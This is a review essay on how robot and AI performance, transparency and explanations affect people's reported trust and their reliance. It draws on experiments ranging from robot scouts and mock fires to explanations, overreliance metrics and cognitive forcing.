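A robot can also lose people's trust by doing something unexpected, even if it makes no mistake. Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024) studied this in *The Journey or the Destination* with 82 participants, who were 24 years old on average. In a virtual training mission, each participant followed a four-legged robot along a planned route to a supply drop, crossing a river by a bridge. The instructions stressed that the team must keep to the plan, but in the next mission the robot left the planned route.

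The robot gave half of the participants short spoken updates throughout both missions and was silent for the other half. As it left the route, it told the first group that it had found a faster one because the river had dried up. At the river, some participants read on the screen that they had crossed and arrived two minutes early. Others read that the riverbed had turned to quicksand and the mission had failed.

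Participants rated the robot's trustworthiness from 1 to 7 at four points in the second mission. Right after the detour began, the silent robot's rating was 1.2 points lower than the talking robot's. The gap narrowed to 1.0 before the outcome and 0.8 after it. In the final ratings, people whose mission succeeded rated the robot 1.6 points higher than people whose mission failed.

Whether transparency or the outcome mattered more depends on which of these ratings one uses. Averaged over all four, transparency made a difference of 0.8 points and the outcome 0.6. But participants learned the outcome just before the last rating, so the first three could not reflect it. In the last rating alone, the outcome made twice as much difference as transparency. That comparison is still slightly imperfect, because the people who would later succeed already thought the robot was more benevolent before it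 left the route.

Kox and colleagues expected an explanation to soften the effect of a failed mission, but the robot lost about as much trust by failing whether or not it had explained itself. With only about 20 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. It also tested a single success or failure, which shows less about reliability than the robot scout's repeated errors.

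### Raising trust, steadying it and making it more selective

All three of the experiments that compared a better robot with a worse one, and more transparency with less, found that both can matter:

| Task | Effect of worse performance on trust | Effect of more transparency on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Watching a squad robot | Lower, with lasting doubts about its reliability | Higher, but only when the robot was collecting or filtering information |
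| Searching buildings with a scout | 2.1 points lower without an explanation, 0.5 points or less with a helpful one | 1.8 points higher for the faulty robot, no significant change for the faultless one |
| Following a robot off its route | 1.6 points lower after a failed mission | 1.2 points higher after the detour, 0.8 points higher at the end |

The best evidence that transparency can raise trust when nothing has gone wrong comes from the first displays for the squad robot. The results for the faultless scout suggest otherwise, although its ratings were so high that they had little room to rise. The results of Kox and colleagues' training mission also suggest otherwise, since participants trusted the talking robot and the silent one about equally. The results may differ because people who used the squad robot's displays tried all four versions and could compare them. Participants in the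 other two experiments met only one robot each, and may not have missed explanations they had never seen.

Kox and colleagues' main result suggests that explanations play a more limited role, keeping trust steady when the robot does something surprising. Lyons (2013), in *Being Transparent about Transparency*, describes a similar finding from a 2003 experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues with a tool that searched pictures of woodland for a target and sometimes got it wrong. People's trust recovered faster after the tool's errors when they knew why it made them. Wang and colleagues object that people received this explanation before they started, so it worked more like an excuse and did not help them tell which of the tool's answers were wrong.

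A robot can also regain trust without revealing anything about how it works. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025), 30 people worked with a four-legged robot that delivered or counted foam bricks. When it failed, trust dropped sharply. The robot then showed a sad face, apologized and asked for a second chance. People regained 44 percent of the lost trust in the delivery task and 38 percent in the counting task. Most of the recovery was in ratings of the robot's interaction and communication, while ratings of its competence recovered only in part.

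This makes it harder to say why people kept trusting the talking robot during its detour. They may have accepted its reason, or they may have been reassured that it spoke at all. An experiment could separate these explanations by having the robot politely announce the detour without giving a reason.

Trust can stay steady without being well calibrated. When the silent robot left the route, its partners could not see the river and could not tell whether the robot was adapting or malfunctioning. Their instructions were to follow the plan, so some loss of trust was reasonable. The explanation prevented that loss whether the robot was about to succeed or fail.

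Other experiments measured whether transparency helps people tell good advice from bad. The 2018 review describes one by Mercado and colleagues, in which participants chose between plans for a group of unmanned vehicles with the help of an agent that was sometimes wrong. They were best at accepting its correct recommendations and rejecting its incorrect ones when the display covered all three levels of Chen and colleagues' model. They also trusted the agent most with that display, and took no longer to decide. In a replication, people again performed best with the fullest display but took longer.

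People can make better decisions with an agent while trusting it less. The same review describes two experiments with RoboLeader, an agent that suggested route changes for a convoy. In the first, one group received only the suggestion, a second also received a reason, such as dense fog ahead, and a third received the reason and the age of the report behind it. People who received just the reason chose better routes and accepted fewer suggestions uncritically, but they reported less trust in RoboLeader than either of the other groups. Adding the age of the report, which was hard to interpret, canceled the benefit.

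Explanations improved decisions with both the robot scout and RoboLeader, but they raised trust in the scout and lowered it in RoboLeader. The mistakes people made without explanations could explain the difference. In the town, people had rejected a good deal of the scout's correct advice, so useful information gave them grounds to trust it more. RoboLeader's reasons gave people something to question in the convoy task, where they had been too ready to go along with the agent. If this is right, average trust can't show whether an explanation helped unless we also know whether people trusted the system too little or too much beforehand.

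People also differ in how they use an explanation. In the second RoboLeader experiment, where participants could see information about both routes, the reasons no longer helped participants in general and seemed to make things worse for people prone to complacency. Training may matter too. Lyons warns against relying on short experiments with novices, because people who know a robot well may see it and depend on it quite differently. Of the 202 people in Wang and colleagues' analysis, one was on active military service and five had worked with something like the robot scout.

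An explanation can also be unreliable. The scout's confidence figure was useful because it fell when the camera had failed, so participants could learn to ignore advice given with less than, for example, 75 percent confidence. Wang and colleagues point out that their model can also produce a robot that overestimates its sensors. Such a robot might report high confidence when it was wrong, and people who followed the same rule would then be put in danger. Kox and colleagues' participants faced a milder version of this problem. In the failed missions, the robot's reason for the detour was mistaken, because the river had not fully dried up. Participants still trusted it more than the robot that had given no reason.

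## Do people act on the trust they report?

Most of the evidence on how performance and transparency affect trust comes from questionnaires. Law and Scheutz (2019), in *Trust*, surveyed 33 recent experiments on trust in robots and found that most used questionnaires and only a few measured trust objectively. Designers usually care about trust ratings because they expect them to predict behavior, such as whether a soldier will send a robot ahead or a doctor will double-check an AI's diagnosis. If people act on the trust they report, a feature that raises ratings should also raise reliance. Otherwise, the questionnaire findings show what people think of machines but do little to help designers prevent misuse or disuse.

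Yu's meta-analysis gives some reason to doubt that people act on the trust they report, since performance was only half as strongly related to trusting behavior as to trusting attitudes. However, that comparison was between different sets of studies. A better test would measure attitudes and behavior in the same people, but Cameron and colleagues note that researchers rarely do this.

### Odd requests from a faulty robot

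*Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015) tested whether people act on the trust they report. Forty people aged 19 to 60 came one at a time to a house that the University of Hertfordshire uses for robot research. Each was supposed to be visiting a friend for lunch, but the friend was out and a domestic robot received them. With some participants, the robot carried out their choices correctly and moved smoothly, while with the others it got a choice wrong and sometimes drove in the wrong direction.

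The robot then asked participants to throw away a pile of unopened letters, pour orange juice into a plant, pick up the friend's laptop to look up a recipe, and log in to the friend's account with a password it gave them.

People who had met the faulty robot rated it as significantly less reliable and trustworthy, but they were about as willing to do what it asked. *Exploring Human Compliance Toward a Package Delivery Robot* (Washburn, Shrestha and colleagues, 2022) reports that 27 of the 40 participants poured the juice when the robot asked. The type of request did make a significant difference, including whether people could undo its effects.

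Cameron and colleagues took this to show that reported trust and compliance were independent, but the experiment was too small to establish that. If each group had 20 people and about two thirds of them complied, a difference in compliance between the groups would have had to be roughly 30 percentage points to be statistically significant. The robot's faults could have stopped quite a few people from complying without the researchers detecting it.

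The faults also had little to do with the requests. In Lee and See's terms, the faults were evidence of the robot's performance, while the requests depended more on its purpose. A participant could reasonably think the robot drove badly and still assume it was passing on its owner's wishes about the mail.

Participants' explanations suggest further reasons for complying. In a companion paper, *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots* (2015), Salem and colleagues report that 26 of the 40 said they were simply following instructions, which the researchers call "autopilot mode." Eight mentioned being in an experiment, and six expressed regret. Some saw the robot as an extension of the researcher, so they may have trusted the university not to let them damage a stranger's belongings.

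They also had little to lose, because the letters, the plant and the laptop belonged to someone else. Lee and See define trust as requiring that the person could be harmed, so it is doubtful that their compliance measured trust. Salem and colleagues acknowledge this problem and see no easy way around it. Ethics boards are unlikely to approve an experiment with real danger, and participants who know a university is running the study may feel safe whatever happens.

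### A guide robot in a mock fire

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, tried to make the stakes feel higher. According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016), they recruited 42 volunteers, mostly college students, without telling them what the study was about. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", steered by a hidden researcher, led each volunteer to a conference room to fill in a survey and read a magazine article. In some trials the robot first went into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice. In others it stopped moving, and an experimenter told the volunteer it had broken down.

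The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot, now lit in red, pointing them to an exit at the back of the building. The way they had come in was marked with exit signs. Every volunteer followed the robot when it had made mistakes only before the alarm. Some volunteers questioned its directions only when it made obvious errors during the emergency, and even then a few followed it toward a dark room blocked by furniture.

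This surprised the researchers because, in earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people had not trusted a robot that had made mistakes. Wagner (2021), who worked on the fire experiment, suggests a reason in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*: people in an emergency tend to be tense and confused, and to react to a robot without considering how well it performs.

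But the volunteers may not have thought they had a choice. Washburn and colleagues report that only a third of them noticed the doorway they had come in by. Washburn's team found something similar when students followed a delivery robot around a university library and it stopped beside an emergency exit. Of the individuals or small groups who followed it, 6 of 14 noticed the exit when the robot made only simple sounds, and none of 6 did when it spoke. These numbers are small, but they suggest a robot can draw people's attention away from their surroundings. Even a volunteer who noticed the doorway and distrusted the robot had a good reason to go the other way, because the hallway was full of smoke.

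The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports that the researchers also considered other explanations. The volunteers may have known they were in no real danger, followed the robot out of politeness, or thought they had to follow it to complete the experiment.

Afterward, the researchers asked the volunteers whether their decision to follow the robot meant that they trusted it. *More Than Trust* (Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues, 2024) argues that this question may have nudged people to say yes. For that study, 46 people watched videos of robots giving instructions and said whether they would comply and why. Of these, 93 percent said they would follow a robot with a partly humanlike body in a fire, but only 25 percent said they would hand the same robot their ID. Besides trust, their reasons included the robot's size, movement and voice.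 People don't always do what they say they would, but the gap suggests that compliance depends heavily on what the robot tells them to do.

In the fire experiment, then, the volunteers' behavior did not follow the robot's past performance. The experiment is weaker evidence that they acted against their own opinions, because nothing in these accounts indicates that they trusted the robot less before the alarm.

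A field study by Serena Booth comes closer to showing that, and its participants were not volunteers who might want to please an experimenter. Booth had a small robot ask people to let it into a student residence. In follow-up interviews, reported by the robotics news site Robohub, people who had felt threatened by the robot were just as likely to have let it in as those who had not. Washburn and colleagues report that most people on their own refused, but groups were much more willing, as were individuals when the robot was carrying cookies.

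### How closely trust and reliance move together

The robots in these experiments asked for favors or gave orders. *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks* (Xie, Bodala and colleagues, 2019) studied a decision closer to ordinary reliance. Its 400 online participants played a game in which a drone searched for targets at one of two locations, which differed in weather and number of targets. Participants could let a partner choose the location, or give up a few points to choose it themselves. The researchers told half the participants that their partner was a robot and half that it was another player. In both cases, the partner was the same software following the same rules.

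Participants reported significantly more trust in the supposed human (p = 0.01) but did not let the human choose significantly more often (p = 0.32). They also thought the human's aims and decisions were more like their own, but they rated the drone's capability about the same in both groups. Participants' decisions may have depended more on how well they had seen the drone perform than on who they thought was directing it.

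Reported trust still helped predict which people with a robot partner would hand over control, but the predictions improved when Xie and colleagues added people's estimates of the robot's capability and its willingness to take risks. Cautious players, for example, were less likely to hand control to a robot they considered a risk-taker, a mismatch that a single trust score doesn't capture.

The little research that tests this question with AI advice has produced similar results. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, reviewed six studies and concluded that when reported trust falls, reliance does not consistently fall to match. Only Klingbeil and colleagues deliberately exposed people to the AI's errors, and they found that reliance fell less than trust did. Fahnenstich and colleagues found that higher risk affected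 what people said about the AI more than how much they relied on it. The other four studies did not measure how reliance changed after an error, so the conclusion rests on very few experiments.

Drops in trust and reliance are also hard to compare because trust ratings and acceptance rates have different units. A drop of one point on a seven-point trust scale is not obviously larger or smaller than a drop of ten percentage points in acceptance. People may also have good reason to keep relying on a system they trust less. Suppose someone gets 70 percent of cases right on their own and believes an AI gets 95 percent right. After seeing it make some errors, they lower their estimate to 80 percent. They now trust the AI much less, but if they can't tell which of its answers are wrong, they should still accept its advice every time.

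In other experiments, ratings and behavior changed together. Law and Scheutz describe one by Xu and Howard in which a robot first gave an obviously right or obviously wrong answer. People who saw the wrong answer rated their trust lower and accepted fewer of the robot's later suggestions. In an experiment by Pedersen and colleagues, people rode in a simulated self-driving car. Those who believed a crash would give them a small electric shock took over the driving more often, and said this was because they did not trust the car.

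In both cases, people were deciding whether to rely on the machine for the task it had done badly or might do badly, unlike in the orange juice experiment. The riders also expected to bear the consequences of a mistake themselves. People may act on their trust more consistently under these conditions, though none of the experiments compared the conditions directly.

### Measuring whether people rely on the right answers

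Fike and colleagues recommend measuring reliance by what people do, such as how often they accept or override advice. But an acceptance rate doesn't show whether the advice was any good. Two further measures do:

- The overreliance rate is the share of a system's wrong outputs that a person accepts.
- The underreliance rate is the share of its right outputs that a person rejects.

For example, suppose an AI answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. A user accepts 76 of the 80 right answers and 14 of the 20 wrong ones. The user agrees with the AI 90 percent of the time, but that figure doesn't show how well they tell right answers from wrong ones. Their overreliance rate, the share of wrong answers they accept, is 70 percent. Their underreliance rate, the share of right answers they reject, is 5 percent. If the user finds the correct answer whenever they reject a wrong one, the two together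 get 82 questions right, 2 more than the AI alone.

The designers then add a new display, and the user accepts more of the AI's answers:

| Measure | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, out of 80 | 76 | 78 |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 20 | 14 | 17 |
| Agreement | 90% | 95% |
| Overreliance rate | 70% | 85% |
| Underreliance rate | 5% | 2.5% |
| Joint accuracy | 82% | 81% |

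With the new display, users accept two right answers that they would have rejected, but also three more wrong ones. Agreement rises by five points while accuracy falls by one. If the designers had measured only agreement, or had only asked users how much they trusted the AI, they might have counted the display as a success.

The result also depends on how good the user is without the AI. If *p* is the share of answers the AI gets right, *O* the overreliance rate, *U* the underreliance rate, and *c* the share of rejected wrong answers that the user replaces with the correct one, then

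joint accuracy = *p*(1 − *U*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *O*)*c*

In the example, *c* is 1. If the user could correct only half of the errors they caught, switching from the old display to the new one would raise joint accuracy from 79 to 79.5 percent, but accepting everything would give 80 percent. A high overreliance rate lowers joint accuracy most when people could have found the right answer themselves.

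The mock fire and the odd requests in the Hertfordshire house can't provide both rates, because neither experiment mixed good instructions with bad ones. When people receive only one kind, those who obey every instruction may look the same as those who can tell good from bad. Wang and colleagues' robot scout gave both right and wrong advice, and both rates fell when it reported its confidence, by the rough estimates given earlier.

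Neither rate shows why someone accepted an answer. They may have checked it and missed the error, or not checked at all, as people often stop checking when a machine is dependable. Recording what they opened and how long they took can help separate the two. The rates also count every error equally, so researchers need to weight errors by the harm they do when accepting a wrong answer could kill someone and rejecting a right one only wastes a few minutes.

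The right measure depends on the question. Questionnaires can show what people believe about a system and why they might avoid it. Agreement shows how often people go along with the system, including when they would have given the same answer anyway. Overreliance and underreliance rates together show whether people can tell the system's good outputs from its bad ones. This applies both to answers and to an agent's requests to approve an action. Joint accuracy shows whether the person and the system do better together than either does alone.

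## Do explanations make people trust AI advice more, and more accurately?

Before language models became the norm, most AI advice was a single prediction or recommendation from a model built for one task, such as estimating the price of an apartment. Many of the most accurate models were too complex for anyone to follow, so researchers looked for ways to explain their outputs. From 2017 to 2021, the US military research agency DARPA ran a program to develop explanations that would help people "appropriately trust" AI, or calibrate their trust (Atf and Lewis, 2025, *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*).

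Most explanations in this research are what researchers call local explanations, which cover one output at a time. For example, an explanation might highlight the words that led a model to call a message offensive, or show how much each fact about a job applicant raised or lowered the applicant's score. The best-known experiments date from 2018 to 2022 and mostly used simple models, so they provide evidence about how people respond to explanations but not about how well current AI can explain its outputs.

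### The average link between explanation and trust

Atf and Lewis searched three databases for studies from 2017 to 2024, mostly excluding generative AI. They found 1,305 and kept 90. The average correlation between explainability and trust was 0.196, with a 95% interval of 0.174 to 0.218, so explainability is associated with about 4 percent of the variation in trust.

The studies' results vary a good deal, and about 78 percent of that variation reflects real differences rather than chance, as measured by a statistic called I². The variance that Atf and Lewis report implies that the true correlation lies between about 0.01 and 0.37 in 95 percent of settings. Some explanations may therefore increase trust quite a lot and others hardly at all.

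Atf and Lewis do not make clear exactly what went into the average. They write that they excluded qualitative studies that did not report statistics, but they also count 30 of their 90 studies as measuring trust with qualitative methods such as interviews and observation. Those 30 may also have reported statistics, but Atf and Lewis do not explain how they got correlations from interviews. Their selection rules also mention a statistic used to check questionnaires. Some of the correlations are probably between people's ratings of how explainable a system is and the same people's ratings of trust. Such correlations are weak evidence of what adding an explanation would do.

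Comparing 0.196 with the 0.34 that Hancock and colleagues found for robot performance doesn't show that performance matters more. The two figures come from different machines, people and ways of measuring trust, and the robot figure is too uncertain to rank above 0.196 with any confidence. Yu calculated both averages for AI and found them about equal.

### Accuracy and explanation in one experiment

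Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, varied accuracy and explanation fidelity in the same experiment. They asked 327 people, 286 of whom gave usable data, to imagine running a company's social media account. Each person sorted 15 tweets into offensive and inoffensive, then sorted 15 "very similar" tweets while seeing an AI's labels. The two sets were the same, so the researchers could see when the AI had changed someone's mind.

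Each participant saw one of three AIs, which were right 97, 76 or 3 percent of the time. The worst had learned from labels that the researchers had reversed. Some participants saw the four words that most influenced the AI's label, some saw four words picked at random, and some saw no highlighting. These were the average trust scores from a questionnaire:

| AI's accuracy | No explanation | Influential words | Random words |
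|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 3% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

Papenmeier and colleagues found that explanations never raised reported trust, and lowered it for the most accurate AI. They suggest that even the words that truly influenced the AI looked odd to people who expected it to reason as they did. They conclude that accuracy matters more for trust than explanations do.

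That conclusion depends heavily on the AI that was wrong 97 percent of the time, which is too inaccurate for anyone to use in practice. Trust in the other two AIs differed by 0.4 points when there was no explanation and by 0.1 when the AI highlighted the words that influenced its decision. Highlighting random words lowered trust in the AI that was 76 percent accurate by 0.4 points, so a nonsensical explanation reduced trust about as much as a 21-percentage-point drop in accuracy.

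Accuracy was also unusually easy to see in this task, because participants had just judged for themselves whether the tweets were offensive. A patient who asks an AI whether a mole is cancerous can't check the answer this way, and may have to judge the AI by other signs.

The participants' behavior did not match their ratings. The AI with 97 percent accuracy mislabeled about one tweet in each set. When it highlighted the words that influenced its label, people switched from the right label to the AI's wrong one in 36 percent of the possible cases. They did so in 17 percent of cases when it highlighted random words and 6 percent when it gave no explanation, even though the group without explanations reported the most trust. But each group had only about 30 people, with roughly one chance each to be misled, and explanations made little difference to how often the other two AIs misled people.

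*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) compared how a model's stated accuracy and its observed accuracy affect trust, without giving people explanations. In the first experiment, 1,994 people predicted whether real speed daters had wanted to meet their dates again. They made a prediction, saw the model's, and could then change their own. The researchers told some people that the model had been right 60, 70, 90 or 95 percent of the time on earlier data, and told others nothing. Everyone saw the same predictions. Halfway through, a screen showed that the model had been right 80 percent of the time so far.

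Before that screen, the stated accuracy accounted for about 6 percent of the variation in how often people who disagreed with the model switched to its answer, compared with about 1 percent afterward. Reported trust followed the same pattern. Paying some participants ten cents for each correct answer made no detectable difference.

Two further experiments, with about 1,800 people in total, varied the accuracy that people observed. When the model had been right only 55 percent of the time, a claimed accuracy of 90 percent rather than 60 no longer made a detectable difference. When the claims were further apart, at 50 and 90 percent, they still mattered after people had seen the results. But people followed the model more if they had seen it perform better, whichever figure they had been told.

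Stating a model's accuracy is a form of transparency. Yin and colleagues found that the stated figure lost much of its influence once people had experienced the model's performance. Before that, it could easily distort their trust. People who were told the model was 95 percent accurate followed it more than people who were told 60 percent, although both groups saw the same predictions.

In a later experiment, *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) also showed people the model's confidence in each prediction. The model's stated and observed accuracy generally affected trust more than its confidence did. This is a problem for calibrating trust, because an overall accuracy figure doesn't indicate which predictions to doubt.

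### Seeing how a model works

A designer can also show people the whole model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, with four experiments and 3,800 participants. In the first, 1,250 people estimated the prices of New York apartments. Most of them had help from a model that added or subtracted a fixed amount for each feature, such as $350,000 for every bathroom. Some people saw this formula and others saw only the price it produced. The formula used either two features or eight, but both versions predicted the same prices for ordinary apartments.

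People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, so they understood it better. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature model. On ordinary apartments, their adjustments to its predictions made the estimates worse on average.

The last test used an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced too high because its formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, however few bedrooms there were. Yet people who could see this formula corrected the price less than people who could not. They also made worse estimates for a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices cut to a tenth, gave much the same results.

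Overtrust doesn't explain well why people who saw the formula corrected the model less. In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula were a quarter of a point more confident in the model, on a five-point scale, than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature one. In the second, the difference in confidence was not significant, but people who saw the formula still corrected the model less on the strange apartment.

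The fourth experiment suggests that the cause was attention instead. When Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues added a note saying that an apartment's layout was unusual, the harm from showing the formula almost disappeared. People seem to have focused so much on the formula that they overlooked the unusual layout. If so, transparency can make people rely more on a model's mistakes without trusting the model much more.

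### Telling right advice from wrong

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) compared the effects of showing people an AI's confidence in a prediction and its reasons for it. According to a summary in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025), confidence scores helped people match their trust to the model's performance, but were not enough to improve the decisions that people and the model made together. Local explanations, which give the reasons for a single prediction, had no noticeable effect on how well people's trust matched the model's performance.

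Better calibrated trust did not lead to better decisions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't help people who also find the question hard and have no better source of information. By contrast, people who doubted the robot scout in Wang and colleagues' study could act on that doubt by putting on protective gear.

People can make better decisions without calibrated trust. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* describes research in which presenting an AI as more confident than it was improved people's accuracy. This can happen when people have been rejecting too much good advice, but overstating the AI's confidence would do harm where people already follow its advice too readily.

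Explanations can similarly improve results without the person exercising any judgment. If an AI is more accurate than the person using it, anything that makes the person accept every answer will raise their accuracy to the AI's level. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted that earlier studies had found benefits from explanations only when the AI alone did better than both the person and the human-AI team. They therefore tested AIs about as accurate as their participants, on three datasets.

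The AI's advice improved people's results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was right, which reduced underreliance but increased overreliance.

A recent experiment shows how this can happen even when an explanation contains clues to the error. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) asked 218 people to rate six applicants for a job in insurance and finance. Participants read each CV and saw an algorithm's rating of how well the applicant suited the job. Three ratings were accurate and three were 40 percent too low. Half of the participants also saw a bar chart of how five facts, such as work experience and English skills, had raised or lowered the rating.

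For one applicant, the chart showed the final grade and English skills as weaknesses, although the CV showed an above-average grade and fluent English. When the ratings were wrong, people who saw the charts stayed closer to the ratings than people who did not, although the researchers had expected such mismatches to alert them. When the ratings were accurate, the charts made little difference.

Participants did trust the algorithm less when it was wrong, by 0.44 points on a five-point scale. According to the statistical analysis, this was because the wrong ratings were unexpected. So people could tell from the CVs that something was wrong with the ratings, and the charts did not help them further. But the wrong ratings came three in a row and were all too low, so the experiment can't show how people would handle occasional errors in both directions.

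One likely reason is that people take an explanation as a sign that the algorithm is competent, when it is meant to help them check the advice. In the experiment by Hunsicker and colleagues, people who saw charts rated their understanding of the algorithm higher than people who did not (3.04 out of 5, compared with 2.58), even though its wrong ratings influenced them more.

*Unveiling the Hidden Layer* (Matschak, Ilja and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence from an online experiment in which 200 people classified prices with an AI's help. Explanations directly reduced the cases in which consulting the AI did harm. But they also made people trust the AI's competence more and see it as more responsible for the decision. Both encouraged overreliance, which led to more harm.

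Papenmeier and colleagues cite a 1978 experiment by Langer and colleagues in which people were more likely to grant a request that came with a reason, even if the reason gave no information. When granting the request had larger consequences, an empty reason was less effective than an informative one. People might likewise read an AI's explanations more critically when a mistake would have larger consequences for them.

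Apparent competence explains only part of why explanations mislead people, however. With the 97 percent AI, highlighting random words misled people about half as often as highlighting the truly influential ones. If any explanation made an AI look competent, the two should have misled people about equally often. Explanations in that experiment also lowered reported trust in the AI. Distraction explains the results of the apartment experiments better than misplaced confidence does.

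Explanations seem to have a small overall effect on people's decisions. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), a meta-analysis, found that people did better with explained AI advice than with no support, but only slightly better than with the advice alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains, so the true benefit may be smaller than the average across studies. The type of explanation made no significant difference.

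### When an explanation is cheap to check

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) argues that an explanation should help most when checking it takes much less effort than doing the task again. Tasks differ in how hard they are to do, and explanations in how hard they are to check, so on this account the results above don't mean that people are simply bad at using explanations.

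For example, finding out by hand whether 8,051 is a prime number takes a while. If an AI answers that it isn't, because 83 × 97 = 8,051, anyone can check the multiplication in a few seconds. But participants could check Hunsicker and colleagues' bar charts only by going back to the CV and judging the applicant themselves, which was their original task.

Accepting an answer without checking it can then be a reasonable choice. Suppose an AI is wrong in 20 percent of cases, and each mistake that a person lets through costs them $1. A check that catches and corrects every mistake is worth 20 cents per case:

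| Effort needed to check | AI wrong in 20% of cases (check worth 20 cents) | AI wrong in 5% of cases (check worth 5 cents) |
|---|---|---|
| Redoing the task: 50 cents | Accept without checking | Accept without checking |
| Checking a good explanation: 10 cents | Check | Accept without checking |

A good explanation makes checking worthwhile when the AI is often wrong. As the AI improves, checking with the same explanation stops being worth the effort, and people will miss a larger share of the mistakes that remain. Requiring a check still makes sense if a mistake harms someone other than the person checking.

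Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations can reduce overreliance even without an added technique to make people think harder. Their account may also explain why Yin's ten-cent bonus had no effect. The bonus gave participants a reason to catch the model's errors, but they had no explanation to help them find those errors.

This gives designers a more useful goal than offering persuasive reasons. A list of influential words or facts describes what the model used, but someone who wants to know whether the model is right still has to redo most of the work. That is true even when the list is faithful to the model. A list that misrepresents the model is worse, and a language model's account of its own reasoning can also be misleading in this way.

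### Deciding before seeing the advice

Designers can also change when people see the advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several ways of making people think first, which they call cognitive forcing functions. One makes people submit their own answer before they see the AI's, another makes them wait for the AI's answer, and a third shows it only if they ask.

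These measures reduced overreliance significantly more than simple explanations did. They were most useful to people with a high "need for cognition," meaning people who enjoy thinking hard. But people tended to trust and like a system less when it helped them perform better, so a company that chose its design by asking users which one they preferred could end up with one that leads to worse decisions.

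Some other evidence favors deciding first. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' third experiment, people priced all the apartments before the researchers introduced the model. Those who then saw its formula were better at correcting its mistakes than people in the earlier experiments, though the researchers did not randomly assign people between experiments. In another study, veterinary radiologists agreed with an AI less often when they had to commit to an answer first.

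Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Not All Trust is the Same* and found the opposite. They had 298 people predict whether 15 university students would graduate or drop out, with advice from a simulated AI that was right about 11 of the 15. Half of the participants saw the AI's prediction immediately. The other half made their own prediction first, then saw the AI's and could change their minds. Some participants in each half also saw the three facts about the student that best fitted the AI's prediction.

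Deciding first increased overreliance. It raised participants' odds of accepting a wrong prediction by nearly 60 percent. Explanations had no significant effect on overreliance. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already worked through a case were more open to a second opinion. The task may have mattered too. Participants who decided first were right 67 percent of the time before they saw the advice, so they often had good reason to doubt their answers.

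This result shows that asking people for an answer first does not always prevent overreliance, but it is not enough to reject cognitive forcing. Every participant saw the same four wrong predictions, and something about those four students could have made the AI's answers convincing. Participants also had no money at stake and did not learn until the end how many decisions they had got right.

The effect of explanations on reported trust also depended on whether people made their own decision before seeing the AI's prediction. Among those who decided first, trust was slightly higher with explanations than without (3.34 against 3.20 out of 5), but among those who saw the prediction at once, it was slightly lower (3.09 against 3.25). This may be one reason why studies of explanation and trust disagree. It can't be the only one, because Papenmeier and colleagues' participants also judged the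 tweets first, and explanations lowered their trust.

The right remedy for overreliance may also depend on the user. Cau and Spano (2025) found that when an AI was wrong and had low confidence in its answer, local explanations reduced overreliance among people with a low need for cognition but increased it among people with a high one. Buçinca and colleagues had found that cognitive forcing helped people with a high need for cognition most, so explanations may be most likely to mislead the people who benefit most from having to think first.

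## What does trust rest on when a language model gives the answer?

Most of the AI advice in the experiments so far was a price, a rating or a label. A language model answers in sentences, usually with reasons. People often ask it things they don't know, which is the main reason to doubt that the robot finding applies to language models, because performance can shape trust only if people can see it. Anyone watching a robot drop an object knows it has failed, but a wrong answer about a medicine can read as smoothly as a right one, and the person who asked may never find out.

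Suppose a robot drops one object in ten and its user sees every drop. The user will correctly conclude that it succeeds 90 percent of the time. Now suppose a language model also gets one answer in ten wrong, but its user notices only one in five of those errors. If the user counts every other answer as a success, the model will seem right 98 percent of the time. A better model, wrong only 5 percent of the time, could seem worse. If the user noticed three in five of its errors, it would seem right 97 percent of the time.

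Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) argue in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* that people infer how trustworthy an AI is from limited cues, so it can seem much more or less trustworthy than it is. But they report that trust falls quickly when people see an algorithm make mistakes, especially on tasks they consider easy. If the visibility of errors is what matters, trust should follow performance where errors are easy to spot and other cues where they are not.

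Robots and language models differ in degree in how easily people can recognize their mistakes. The robot scout's wrong advice about buildings was also hard to recognize, and a user can easily tell that a language model has made a mistake when the program it wrote does not run.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

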